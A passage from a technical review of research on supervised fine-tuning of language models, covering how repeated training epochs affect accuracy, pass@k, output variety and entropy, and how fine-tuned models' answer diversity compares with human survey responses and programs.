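Instruction following, which the IFEval benchmark tests with explicit instructions, can suffer more. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used practical tasks such as support and leasing, IFEval scores fell as epochs increased in about half of the model-task combinations. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before any fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs on the support task and 0.34 after eight. Validation loss also rose after about two epochs, and fresh examples lowered it where repeated passes did not. Yet the judged quality of answers on the trained task held steady, so outside mathematics, too, validation loss can rise without answers getting worse.

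### A replication with a larger model

Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-14B-Base, fixing training at 640 updates on batches of 32 traces. Eight epochs on about 2,500 traces gave 61.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 48.0% and 46.8% for one epoch on about 20,000 traces. Repetition also gave higher scores on programming problems (51.7% vs. 45.4%) and IFEval (63.4% vs. 59.8%).

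A further run of eight epochs on all 20,000 traces did better still, reaching 66.0% on AIME 2024 and 63.3% on GPQA. The researchers used batches of 256 to stay within 640 updates, so this run processed eight times as much text as the others. It shows that a developer with enough computing power gains from both more traces and more passes.

They then looked for the point at which repetition does harm. Sixteen epochs caused no general decline when the learning rate fell gradually during training. With a constant rate, some scores outside mathematics dropped late in the run. When the researchers also doubled the rate, mathematics scores fell too and responses grew longer again. How many epochs are too many therefore depends partly on the learning rate. Their results are average accuracies, which replicate the gain in accuracy but don't show whether outputs became less varied.

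### Repeating a problem or repeating a text

Sheikh separated the effect of repeating texts from the effect of having few problems. Qwen3.5-9B-Base wrote solutions to competition problems, and Sheikh used LoRA to train three copies of the model on correct solutions for the same number of updates. The first copy trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each. The second trained on 4,480 solutions once each. The third trained on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but usually with a different solution each time.

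Because the base model was the demonstrator, its probabilities could serve as the standard of comparison. Sheikh took text that the base model had written and computed

B = average of [log p_base(token) − log p_trained(token)]

The estimated KL divergence per token between the demonstrator and the trained model was 0.111 nats for the copy that repeated its texts and almost zero for the other two. All three copies trained only on correct solutions, so selecting for correctness can't explain the difference. The result matches the argument about fresh and recorded answers.

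Most of this divergence (63%) came from positions where the trained model kept the base model's top choice and became more certain of it. At those positions, the model was less varied than its demonstrator. This happened long before full memorisation, since the trained model's top choice matched only 90.7% of the tokens in its training texts, compared with 85.1% for the base model. However, the measure covers single tokens along a text, so it doesn't show how many different solutions the model would write.

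None of this showed in the models' accuracy, which was about 95% for all three. But when Sheikh trained them for one more epoch on 8,544 everyday instructions, the copy that had repeated its texts fell to 86.0%, while the others stayed near 95%. Sharper predictions may not be the cause. A fourth copy trained once on solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which gave it three quarters of the divergence without any repetition. It kept its accuracy even after harsher later training. The damage was also easy to reverse. After one of the harsher tests, five updates of reasoning training restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

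Repetition may also be a drawback before reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Kopiczko and colleagues on the value of training long enough, but warns that heavy SFT may be undesirable when reinforcement learning follows. Sheikh points to experiments by Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2026) in which more epochs could produce a better model after SFT but a worse one after reinforcement learning. Lost variety is one possible reason, because reinforcement learning can reward a good solution only if the model tries it.

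## Maths, code and games: variety measured epoch by epoch

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 followed models through SFT on a fixed dataset and sampled repeatedly from several checkpoints. Their datasets are mostly larger than LIMA's. Later checkpoints have had more updates as well as more epochs, so the studies can't completely isolate the effect of repetition, but they do show how accuracy and variety change during a single run.

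### More accurate on one attempt, worse over hundreds

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They trained it to give the final answer at once, with no working. After each of four epochs, they tested it on 500 new problems with up to about 4,000 attempts at each. (They write pass@N for what other papers call pass@k.)

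| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

By the fourth epoch, a single attempt was more likely to be right than after the first, but 256 attempts solved about a third fewer problems. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model behaved similarly, and its pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%.

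To see how this can happen, take one problem and let p be the probability that an attempt is right. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

On a single problem, a higher p always gives a higher pass@N. But a test score is an average over many problems, and the average of p says little about the average of pass@N. Compare a model with the same small chance on every problem with one that is nearly certain of its answer each time, and usually wrong:

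| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5% on every problem | 5.0% | 56.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| p = 99% on 8% of problems, 0.01% on the rest | 7.9% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 38.3% |

The second model is more accurate but does far worse with many attempts. Raising p from 50% to 90% on one problem leaves pass@256 at about 100%. Lowering p from 1% to 0.1% on another reduces accuracy on that problem by less than one point, but cuts its pass@256 from 92% to 23%. As a rough guide, N attempts have a 63% chance of finding the answer when p is 1/N, so pass@16 depends mostly on how many problems have a p of at least several percent, and pass@256 on how many have a p above about 0.4%.

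Llama moved toward the second model. If all the test problems had been equally hard for it, its accuracy would have given a pass@16 of 51% after the first epoch and 71% after the fourth. The actual figures were 30.0% and 22.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. The probability of the model's greedy answer rose over the epochs, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct.

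They also prove that the best level of confidence depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has narrowed a problem down to two answers, one with a 60% chance of being right and the other with a 40% chance. With one attempt, it should always give the likelier answer. With two attempts, it should give that answer 60% of the time, and with 16 attempts, 51%. Falling pass@N therefore shows that a model has become too confident for someone who plans to sample many times, which is a different standard from matching the demonstrators.

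Each problem in this experiment has a single correct answer, apart from differences in notation, so the demonstrators' entropy is zero and no model could be less varied than they are. A perfect model would also have zero entropy. Llama's fault was that it came to concentrate its probability on wrong answers.

Very large numbers of attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. After one epoch, Llama solved 80.5% of the AIME 2024 problems within about 4,000 attempts, although only 0.2% of its single attempts were right. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 4,000 random guesses would include the right one 98% of the time, and pass@N at that scale mainly measures how widely a model guesses.

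The damage can begin before any example repeats. When the first epoch was 86% complete, Chen and colleagues calculated that an update on the easiest problems the model had not yet seen would lower its success with 256 attempts. Repetition therefore can't be the only cause, though it may add to the damage because memorised problems become easy.

### Solutions that grow more alike

The MATH experiment could not directly show how varied the model's solutions were, because the model wrote none. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on worked solutions to 30,000 rephrased school and competition problems, then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Accuracy kept improving with training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early, then declined.

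The researchers also measured how much Gemma's 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem differed. They counted distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and they compared the meanings of the solutions with a text-embedding model. Variety was lower at later checkpoints on all three measures. The sequences of operations are the most informative, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will give fewer different final answers anyway. The researchers conclude that the model puts most of its probability on "a single reasoning trace" per problem. However, they counted correct and incorrect solutions together, so part of the decline could come from the model making fewer wrong calculations.

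They relate pass@k to two quantities, the average accuracy m and the variance v of accuracy across problems:

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − m)² + v]^(k/2)

The formula is exact for two attempts, because the average of (1 − p)² is (1 − m)² + v. A model with 60% accuracy and a variance of 0.05 has a pass@2 of 79%. If training raises accuracy to 70% and variance to 0.15, pass@2 falls to 76%. Variance increased in the experiment, as Gemma's accuracy on individual problems moved towards 0% or 100%. For more than two attempts, the formula gives only an upper limit, so a rise in variance makes a fall in pass@k likely but not certain.

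Dang and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a linear classifier that sorted random points into two classes. Once the classifier had separated its training points, its weights kept growing and its probabilities on new points moved towards 0 or 1. Pass@k fell as accuracy improved. This supports, at least for linear models, the earlier inference that growing scores also make a model more confident on new prompts.

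The sampling settings can exaggerate the loss of variety. Most of these tests used nucleus sampling at 0.9, which cuts off more of a model's possible solutions as its predictions sharpen. In an appendix, the researchers compare sampling methods on Qwen, using the best temperature for each. With nucleus sampling, pass@8 fell from 75.7% at the best checkpoint to 69.4% at the last. With what they call naive sampling, presumably without a cut-off, it fell from 76.0% to 73.7%. In the main text, the researchers attribute some of the best-checkpoint results to Gemma, so the comparison may mix two models. If the labels in the appendix are right, the cut-off caused more than half of the decline under nucleus sampling.

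Raising the temperature recovered some pass@k but lowered accuracy. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint worked better.

### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

A model that stops making mistakes necessarily loses some variety, because wrong answers count as variety too. In a simple board game, a program can find every optimal move, so researchers can calculate how much variety a given level of accuracy allows. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports this calculation for ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants with larger or three-dimensional boards.

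They used LoRA to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as an assistant, on a fixed number of examples per game. They tested it before training and after 1, 6, 12 and 18 epochs, or after 1, 4, 8 and 12 for the variant with a 5-by-5 board. Each test sampled eight moves for each of 200 positions, half of which came from the training data.

Suppose a position has n legal moves, of which k are optimal, and the model gives the optimal moves a total probability of p. Its entropy is highest if it spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and 1 − p evenly over the others. In bits, the maximum is

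H_max(p) = h₂(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the move will be optimal, and the other two are the uncertainty about which move it will be within each group. Sha and colleagues average this over all positions and call it the iso-accuracy entropy ceiling. They leave out positions where every move is optimal, because any model would score 100% there.

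With six legal moves, two of them optimal, the ceiling is as follows:

| Probability of an optimal move | Highest possible entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 33% (random play) | 2.58 |
| 50% | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.57 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

A model could give one optimal move a probability of 88%, the other 2%, and each of the four bad moves 2.5%. Its accuracy would be 90% and its entropy 0.81 bits. Compared with random play, higher accuracy accounts for 1.02 bits of the lost entropy. The other 0.76 bits are lost mainly because the model prefers one of two equally good moves.

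Qwen's entropy usually dropped steeply in the first few epochs, faster than its accuracy rose, and ended up well below the ceiling. The effect was strongest when the training data gave only one optimal move per position, and models trained this way often became nearly deterministic long before they were accurate. When the data included all the optimal moves, the models stayed closer to the ceiling.

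The two datasets had the same positions and the same number of examples. A position with three optimal moves appeared three times in each, with the same move every time in the first dataset and a different move each time in the second. The second dataset's better result fits the season example with several recorded answers.

The one-move data came from a program that always gave the first optimal move on its list, so the demonstrator's entropy was zero. A model that always plays this move is below the ceiling but exactly as varied as its demonstrator. Faithful imitation can't explain why a model would be certain of a bad move, though, so the early collapse must also involve overconfidence.

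For the dataset with all the optimal moves, the ceiling at 100% accuracy equals demonstrator entropy if each move appears equally often. The distance from the ceiling is then a more meaningful sign of narrowing, but eight samples exaggerate it because small samples understate entropy, as in the season example. Eight samples can show at most 3 bits, while an even choice among 25 moves has 4.6. This bias is small for nearly deterministic models, so the collapse on one-move data is more certain than the smaller loss on the dataset with all the optimal moves.

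Another problem may have the opposite effect. The researchers state that no policy with the same average accuracy can have higher average entropy than the ceiling. That isn't true if they used the same p for every position, as the formula suggests, because random play has the highest entropy and its accuracy varies between positions. The true ceiling would then be somewhat higher, and the models' loss of variety greater.

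Sha and colleagues also tried to restore variety by raising the temperature. They measured the entropy of whole games played by the original model and by a model trained on one move per position, both without reasoning. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the original model's entropy by 0.73 and the fine-tuned model's by only 0.09. Temperature would also have little effect on a model that gives one move a probability of 99.99% and another 0.01%. Even at a temperature of 1.3, it would choose the first move 99.9% of the time.

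### Entropy in two code models

Programming allows a similar check on accuracy, because tests can verify any program that works. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the base models Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems, each with a short chain of reasoning written by the teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran the training with three random seeds and sampled 128 solutions at a temperature of 1 for each of 40 problems from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

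| Epochs | Qwen entropy (nats) | Qwen pass@1 / @10 / @64 | DeepSeek entropy (nats) | DeepSeek pass@1 / @10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% / 66.3% / 93.2% | 0.399 | 35.1% / 83.8% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% / 66.0% / 90.1% | 0.274 | 38.3% / 86.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% / 65.5% / 90.7% | 0.289 | 39.4% / 85.7% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% / 67.5% / 90.2% | 0.285 | 41.3% / 85.2% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% / 70.0% / 89.7% | 0.185 | 41.3% / 85.4% |

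Entropy fell by 47% in Qwen and 54% in DeepSeek. Despite DeepSeek's larger percentage fall, Aphale and Liu describe it as stable and Qwen as collapsed, because DeepSeek's entropy stayed above 0.18 nats. They had set that threshold using Qwen's results. When they trained DeepSeek further, to 9.6 epochs with one seed, its entropy varied between 0.19 and 0.28 nats with no clear trend.

These entropies describe only the first token of an answer, so they can't show how much the programs themselves varied. Qwen's fall from 0.227 to 0.120 nats would result if the model had two possible first tokens and went from about a 94/6 split to about a 97/3 split. A short warm-up had taught the models to write their reasoning before the code, so the first token may even be the marker that opens the reasoning. In that case, the entropy would mostly measure how well a model had learned the format.

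Pass@k is a better measure of that variety. Qwen's pass@10 rose by 3.7 points while its pass@64 fell by 3.5. With 40 test problems, 3.5 points is between one and two problems, and most of the fall came in the second epoch. Up to 5.8 epochs, Qwen lost little of its ability to produce a working program when given many attempts, even though its first-token entropy nearly halved.

Aphale and Liu then trained the checkpoints further with reinforcement learning. Qwen's highest pass@10 was 80.6% when it started from the one-epoch checkpoint and 48.1% when it started from the 5.8-epoch one. DeepSeek reached between 86% and 89% from every checkpoint they tried.

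Validation loss may predict a model's quality after reinforcement learning better than its quality immediately after SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models trained on mathematics, reports that loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k at large k predict the outcome of reinforcement learning much better than accuracy after SFT does. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), which studies a small model for wireless communication problems, validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose only to about 0.71. Yet starting reinforcement learning from the final SFT checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one.

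### Why pass@k rises in some experiments

Pass@k does not always fall with more training. In two of the studies it rose in one setting and fell or levelled off in another:

| Experiment | Starting model | Training examples | Epochs | Text before the final answer | Pass@k with more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, base | 12,000 | 1–4 | None | Pass@16 peaks at epoch 2, pass@256 falls throughout |
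| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, base | MATH problems with solutions | 1–5 | Worked solution | Pass@64 rises, then levels off |
| Dang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 30,000 | 1–10 | Short worked solution | Pass@4 and pass@32 peak early, then fall |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 114,000 | 1–5 | Long chain of reasoning | Pass@16 and pass@32 rise more and more slowly |
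| Aphale and Liu | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, base | 5,000 | 1–5.8 | Short chain of reasoning | Pass@10 rises, pass@64 falls slightly |
| Aphale and Liu | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, base | 5,000 | 1–5.8 | Short chain of reasoning | Pass@10 rises, then levels off |

The number of attempts explains some of the disagreement. The Qwen code model improves at 10 attempts but gets worse at 64, and the direct-answer Llama improved between the first and second epochs at 16 attempts but not at 256. A study that stops at 16 attempts can easily miss a loss of rare solutions, because gains on problems the model solves fairly often outweigh it.

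Dataset size alone doesn't explain whether pass@k rises or falls. It fell with 30,000 examples, and it rose when Kopiczko and colleagues replaced 51,200 traces seen once with 400 traces repeated 128 times. Small sets may still do more harm if everything else is equal, but none of these studies varied the number of examples while keeping epochs and updates fixed.

The starting model affects how much pass@k can rise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and tested on AIME problems that it often failed. Training could raise p on many of them at once, which increases pass@k even if the share of distinct answers falls, as it did in this run. Once a model has learned what it can from the data, further training mostly makes its likely answers even more likely, and pass@k levels off or declines. The measurements in the table also start after the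 first epoch, so they would miss any rise during that epoch.

Answer length seems to matter more than the amount of data. Chen and colleagues trained the same Llama model on MATH problems with worked solutions, and its accuracy rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% by the third epoch, and the drop to 60.9% after the fifth was within the margin of error. The model's confidence in its most common answer grew much less than in the direct-answer experiment. This is the closest available comparison between short and long answers, although the two runs used different batch sizes.

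A long solution gives the model many chances to choose a different token. If it chose the most likely token 99% of the time, it would repeat the same two-token answer in 98% of attempts, but the same 500-token solution in fewer than 1%. Length increases variety in the text more reliably than in the conclusion, because different solutions can end in the same answer. In 21 of 24 board-game comparisons, Qwen's moves were less varied when it reasoned first, and in the other three they were almost deterministic either way.

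A drop in unfinished answers can completely hide a loss of variety. If an attempt finishes with probability f, and a finished attempt is right with probability a, then an attempt is right with probability p = f × a. When training raises f from 30% to 90% on every problem, a can fall by almost two thirds without lowering pass@k. This matters most for long chains of reasoning, and hardly at all when the answer is a number or a move. Researchers could remove most of the effect by sampling the same number of finished attempts from each checkpoint and counting the different correct solutions among them.

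## Survey answers and programs: model variety compared with human variety

An opinion survey asks thousands of people the same question, so it shows how much the people who supply the training answers disagree, which an ordinary instruction set can't. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned models on survey answers and on programs by many authors, then compared the variety of the models' output with that of people's. With enough data, the models' output became about as varied as people's. But these datasets held many people's answers to each question, unlike instruction sets such as LIMA's, and no training run on human data lasted more than three epochs.

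### The collision ratio

The comparison uses collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If q(y) is again how often the demonstrators give answer y,

C(q) = Σ q(y)²

In the drinks example, this gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 for the demonstrators and 0.82 for the "tea" model. The collision ratio divides the model's value by the demonstrators':

R = C(p) / C(q)

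The ratio for the "tea" model is 0.82 / 0.46, or about 1.78. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than the demonstrators, and one below 1 means it is more varied. The model that splits its answers evenly has a ratio of 0.72. The inverse of C is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would match just as often. This number is 2.2 for the demonstrators and 1.2 for the "tea" model.

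The model that outputs "water" most often has a ratio of exactly 1 even though its probabilities are wrong. The ratio also barely reflects rare answers. If 1% of people give some answer, a model that never gives it but is otherwise accurate has a ratio of only about 1.02.

With a similarity score between 0 and 1 in place of exact matches, C becomes the average similarity of two answers.

### Why the ratio can end above or below 1

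Skobelev and colleagues ask what ratio to expect if one repeats the whole training run many times, each time with a new sample of data. Let b(y) be the probability that the models give answer y on average, minus the demonstrators' q(y). Then

expected R = 1 + [variance + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ q(y) b(y)] / C(q)

The variance is how much the models' probabilities differ from run to run, summed over all answers. The second term is the squared bias. Neither term can be negative, so they can only raise the ratio. The third term, the alignment, is positive if the models tend to give the demonstrators' favourite answers too much probability and negative if they tend to give them too little.

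Suppose each run memorises one randomly drawn answer to the season prompt. Averaged over runs, every season gets 25%, so there is no bias and the last two terms are zero. Each model always gives its memorised answer, so the ratio is 1 / 0.25 = 4, and all of the excess is variance. In the opposite case, every model keeps an even split between tea, coffee and water. The variance is then zero, the squared bias is 0.127 and the alignment is −0.253, which gives the ratio of 0.72.

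Fine-tuning on a limited sample therefore has no built-in direction, as the researchers emphasise. But the season case is much closer to repeated training on a small instruction set. If a model reproduces the recorded frequencies of n answers to a prompt, and N is the effective number of demonstrator answers, the expected ratio is

1 + (N − 1) / n

With four equally likely seasons, the ratio is 4 for one recorded answer, 1.75 for four answers and 1.1 for thirty. The formula is exact for recorded frequencies but not for a neural network, because a network applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

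### A bound that depends on the true distribution

A second result limits how far the model's variety can be from the demonstrators':

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(q ‖ p)

The proof begins by writing collision probability as an average over pairs of answers, in which a matching pair counts as 1 and any other pair as 0. Drawing the pairs from the model instead of the demonstrators changes this average by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Because the two answers in a pair are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

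For the "tea" model, the KL divergence is 0.31 nats, so the gap can be at most 0.56, and it is 0.36. A large KL divergence doesn't imply a large gap, since the "water" model has a divergence of 0.90 nats and no gap.

The q in this formula covers all the answers that demonstrators would give, not just the recorded ones, so a low training loss doesn't make the bound small. The model that gives "autumn" a probability of 97% has a training loss of 0.03 nats, but its KL divergence from people's answers is 2.08 nats and its collision gap is 0.69. The theorem also doesn't show that fine-tuning will bring this divergence close to zero.

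The bound is also weak for long answers, because it uses the KL divergence of the whole answer and a collision gap can never exceed 1. In Sheikh's experiment, the copy that repeated its texts had a divergence of 0.111 nats per token, and at that rate the bound stops being useful after nine tokens.

### Synthetic languages

To measure the three terms directly, Skobelev and colleagues invented two languages in which a known formula gives the probability of each next token from the previous 16 tokens. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers at each of 100 dataset sizes.

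In the first language, the models started from random parameters, which spread their probability over many tokens. The models trained on the least data remained more varied than the language, and most of the others became less varied than it.

In the second, the researchers first trained the models to favour 32 common tokens, so the average ratio started at 5.2. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, it was still 4.5, but for a different reason. At the start, nearly all the excess came from favourites that the models shared. After fine-tuning, variance alone was larger than the whole excess, because each model now had its own favourites, which depended on the examples it was trained on. Similarly, Carlsson and colleagues got models with different top choices when they changed the order of their stories.

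This is the experiment most like repeated training on a small set. Each example recorded one next token, and every model received 4,000 updates, so each example was repeated far more often in a set of 500 than in a set of a million. More data eventually brought the models closer to the language's variety. However, repetitions fell as the number of examples grew, so the result can't separate their effects.

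### Four assistants and three opinion surveys

The survey experiment used the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), both from the United States, and data from 22 countries in the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, then asked one survey question with lettered options. The recorded answer was the letter that a real respondent fitting that description had chosen.

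The researchers read the models' probabilities for the letters directly, which avoids sampling error. For humans, they computed how often two different respondents in the same demographic group gave the same answer, using only groups with at least 60 answers to the question. Counting pairs of different people removes the bias that makes small samples look less varied than they are.

All four models were already assistants before the researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA for three epochs. The smallest training sets had about ten examples, and the largest had between 1.5 and 4.7 million, depending on the survey. The table gives median collision ratios before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning at the dataset size with the highest ratio, and after fine-tuning on the full dataset. It covers models that completed all three epochs.

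| Starting model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 / 1.95 / 1.00 | 2.42 / 1.92 / 1.00 | 2.05 / 1.95 / 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 / 2.19 / 1.01 | 2.92 / 2.72 / 1.01 | 2.53 / 2.43 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 / 1.18 / 1.00 | 2.02 / 1.76 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 1.97 / 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 / 2.22 / 0.99 | 1.04 / 1.39 / 1.02 | 1.10 / 1.34 / 1.01 |

Three of the models began well below human variety, with ratios of 1.61 to 2.92. Qwen3.5-2B began close to it, but small training sets reduced its variety. On the GSS its ratio rose to 2.22, meaning it lost more than half of its effective number of answers, and it recovered only with more data. No run had more than three epochs, so a small dataset can evidently push a model well below human variety without much repetition.

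The main results use early stopping, which keeps an earlier version of the model if validation loss begins to rise. With more than about 3,000 examples, every early-stopped model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey. On the full datasets, the models that completed all three epochs did just as well. Training for 15 epochs, long past the lowest validation loss, as some developers do, is a quite different procedure from both of these.

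### Why 3,000 examples were enough

Most of the prompts in a set of 3,000 also had only one recorded answer. The GSS has 376 questions and 2,512 demographic groups, so 3,000 examples include about eight answers to each question, but hardly ever two from the same group. A model that memorised each prompt separately would have become nearly deterministic. The models instead seem to have treated a question as much the same whoever was answering, like the rewordings of the season question. They may also have learned from other questions how much people usually disagree.

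LIMA's prompts provide far fewer repeated samples from the same distribution. A request for a short story and a question about mathematics draw on different distributions, and neither comes with a second person's answer to correct for the first.

Other work supports recording more than one answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compares training on a group's full distribution of answers with training on only its most common answer. Training on the full distribution gave much better predictions, while training on the single answer failed to capture the diversity of opinion. This is a harsher test than LIMA's, though, because always recording the majority's answer biases the data, whereas recording one random person's answer does not bias it on average. In *Learning to vary* (2025), models became better at reproducing human variability after fine-tuning on several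 people's choices of the next word in each context.

### How close the survey models came

A median ratio near 1 could hide large errors in both directions, so Skobelev and colleagues also compared the distributions. On the full datasets, the median total variation distance fell from between 0.318 and 0.763 to between 0.057 and 0.109. A distance of 0.057 means that moving 5.7% of the model's probability between options would make its distribution match people's answers exactly. The median collision gap fell to between 0.018 and 0.031. The median KL divergences, 0.012 to 0.045 nats, would be consistent with gaps several times as large.

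These comparisons include respondents whose answers were in the training data. A further test used only people whose answers had played no part in training or in deciding when to stop it. The full-data ratios were then 1.03 to 1.08, still close to human variety. The total variation distances were larger, at 0.187 to 0.282, but many of these groups had only a few answers, which makes the human frequencies unreliable.

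This test used new people but asked questions the models had trained on. It shows that the models learned how opinions vary on those questions, but it does not show whether they would match people on questions they had never seen.

Survey answers are also only one letter long. Skobelev and colleagues give an idealised example of a language with 100 equally likely next tokens and 1,000 recorded examples of every context. The expected ratio is about 1.10 for one token and about 112 for 50 tokens.

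### Programs from CodeNet

CodeNet is a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. It includes about 1.8 million accepted Python programs, nearly 600 per problem on average. Skobelev and colleagues trained the same four models on these programs without early stopping, for up to three epochs per dataset, and tested the final models. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem at a temperature of 1.

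To compare programs, the researchers turned each one into a tree that shows its structure but not the names of its variables. They then counted the smallest number of nodes that one would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / (nodes in first tree + nodes in second tree)

Two programs of 34 nodes each that differ by two edits have a similarity of 0.97. The table gives the median ratio of the models' average similarity to that of people, on the same problems before and after training. It also gives the share of outputs that were valid Python.

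| Starting model | Ratio before | Ratio after | Valid before | Valid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

Some models began with more variety than humans and others with less. All moved closer to the human level, although Gemma 2 was already very close. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce excess variety as well as restore lost variety.

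The Qwen results before training are less reliable. The larger model's default settings made it write out its reasoning first, and only 13.5% of its outputs were valid programs. The comparison also leaves out invalid programs and doesn't check whether the valid ones solve the problem. A model could match the human level of variety partly by making varied mistakes, while all the human programs were correct.

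Ratios of similarity also look closer to 1 than ratios of exact matches. If programs by different people had an average similarity of 0.5, a model that always wrote the same program would have a ratio of only 2. Gemma 3's starting ratio of 1.64 may therefore reflect a severe lack of variety.

As in the surveys, the training and test programs came from the same problems, so these models had also seen many answers to each test prompt.

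### Questions outside the training set

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning brought models' answer distributions closer to people's, but that the fine-tuned models had more difficulty with new questions than with new countries.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) fine-tuned the assistant model Qwen 3.5 9B for up to three epochs on 100,000 answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. The model's answers to six other questions from the survey then became less varied. The ratio of their standard deviation to that of people's answers in the same country fell from 0.73 to 0.68, where a ratio below 1 means the model's answers vary less than people's. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, about the same as always choosing each question's most common answer.

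This result doesn't necessarily contradict those of Skobelev and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Ziaei used greedy decoding, so the model gave only its most likely answer for each description of a person. If 60% of the people who fit a description chose one option and 40% another, a perfectly calibrated model would give the first option every time. Ziaei estimates that even the best predictor of each description's average answer would have a ratio of 0.31. The value of 0.68 therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model's probabilities were narrower than people's answers.

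The average also combines errors in opposite directions. When asked how important family is, the fine-tuned model gave everyone in a country the same answer. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, its answers were more spread out than people's, with a ratio of 1.32.

A temperature test gives clearer evidence of overconfidence, but Ziaei ran it on a version of the same model trained by preference optimisation, not on the one trained with SFT. Preference optimisation makes a respondent's own answer more likely than another person's. The resulting model's top answer was right about 53% of the time. If the model had been calibrated, sampling at a temperature of 1 would have produced a different answer about 47% of the time, but it did so only 7.1% of the time.

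The same study found a much larger fall in a separate comparison. The base model Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, meaning its answers were more spread out than people's, while the Tulu 3 version, trained with SFT on general instructions, had a ratio of 0.59. The ratio fell to 0.81 for five rich Western countries and to 0.43 for seven other countries. Survey respondents didn't write the Tulu 3 training answers, so this model was less varied than the public but not necessarily less varied than whoever wrote those answers. Greedy decoding also affects these values.

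Matching the spread of people's answers is also easier than matching the answers themselves. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), fine-tuning brought the variance of two models' answers closer to the human level. In a statistical test, however, one model's distributions still differed from people's on 21 of 22 questions, and the other's differed on all 22.

### Stories, translations and other open-ended text

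In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of longer model text with several human answers per prompt. They drew ten answers from each model without any cut-off and measured how much the answers differed in wording, grammar and meaning.

GPT-2, fine-tuned on stories from a Reddit forum, was moderately more varied than the forum's writers. Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model fine-tuned further to simplify sentences, was somewhat less varied than people doing the same task. A translation model was far less varied than human translators. In one case, ten translators produced six German renderings of "reacted cautiously", while all ten of the model's translations used the same one.

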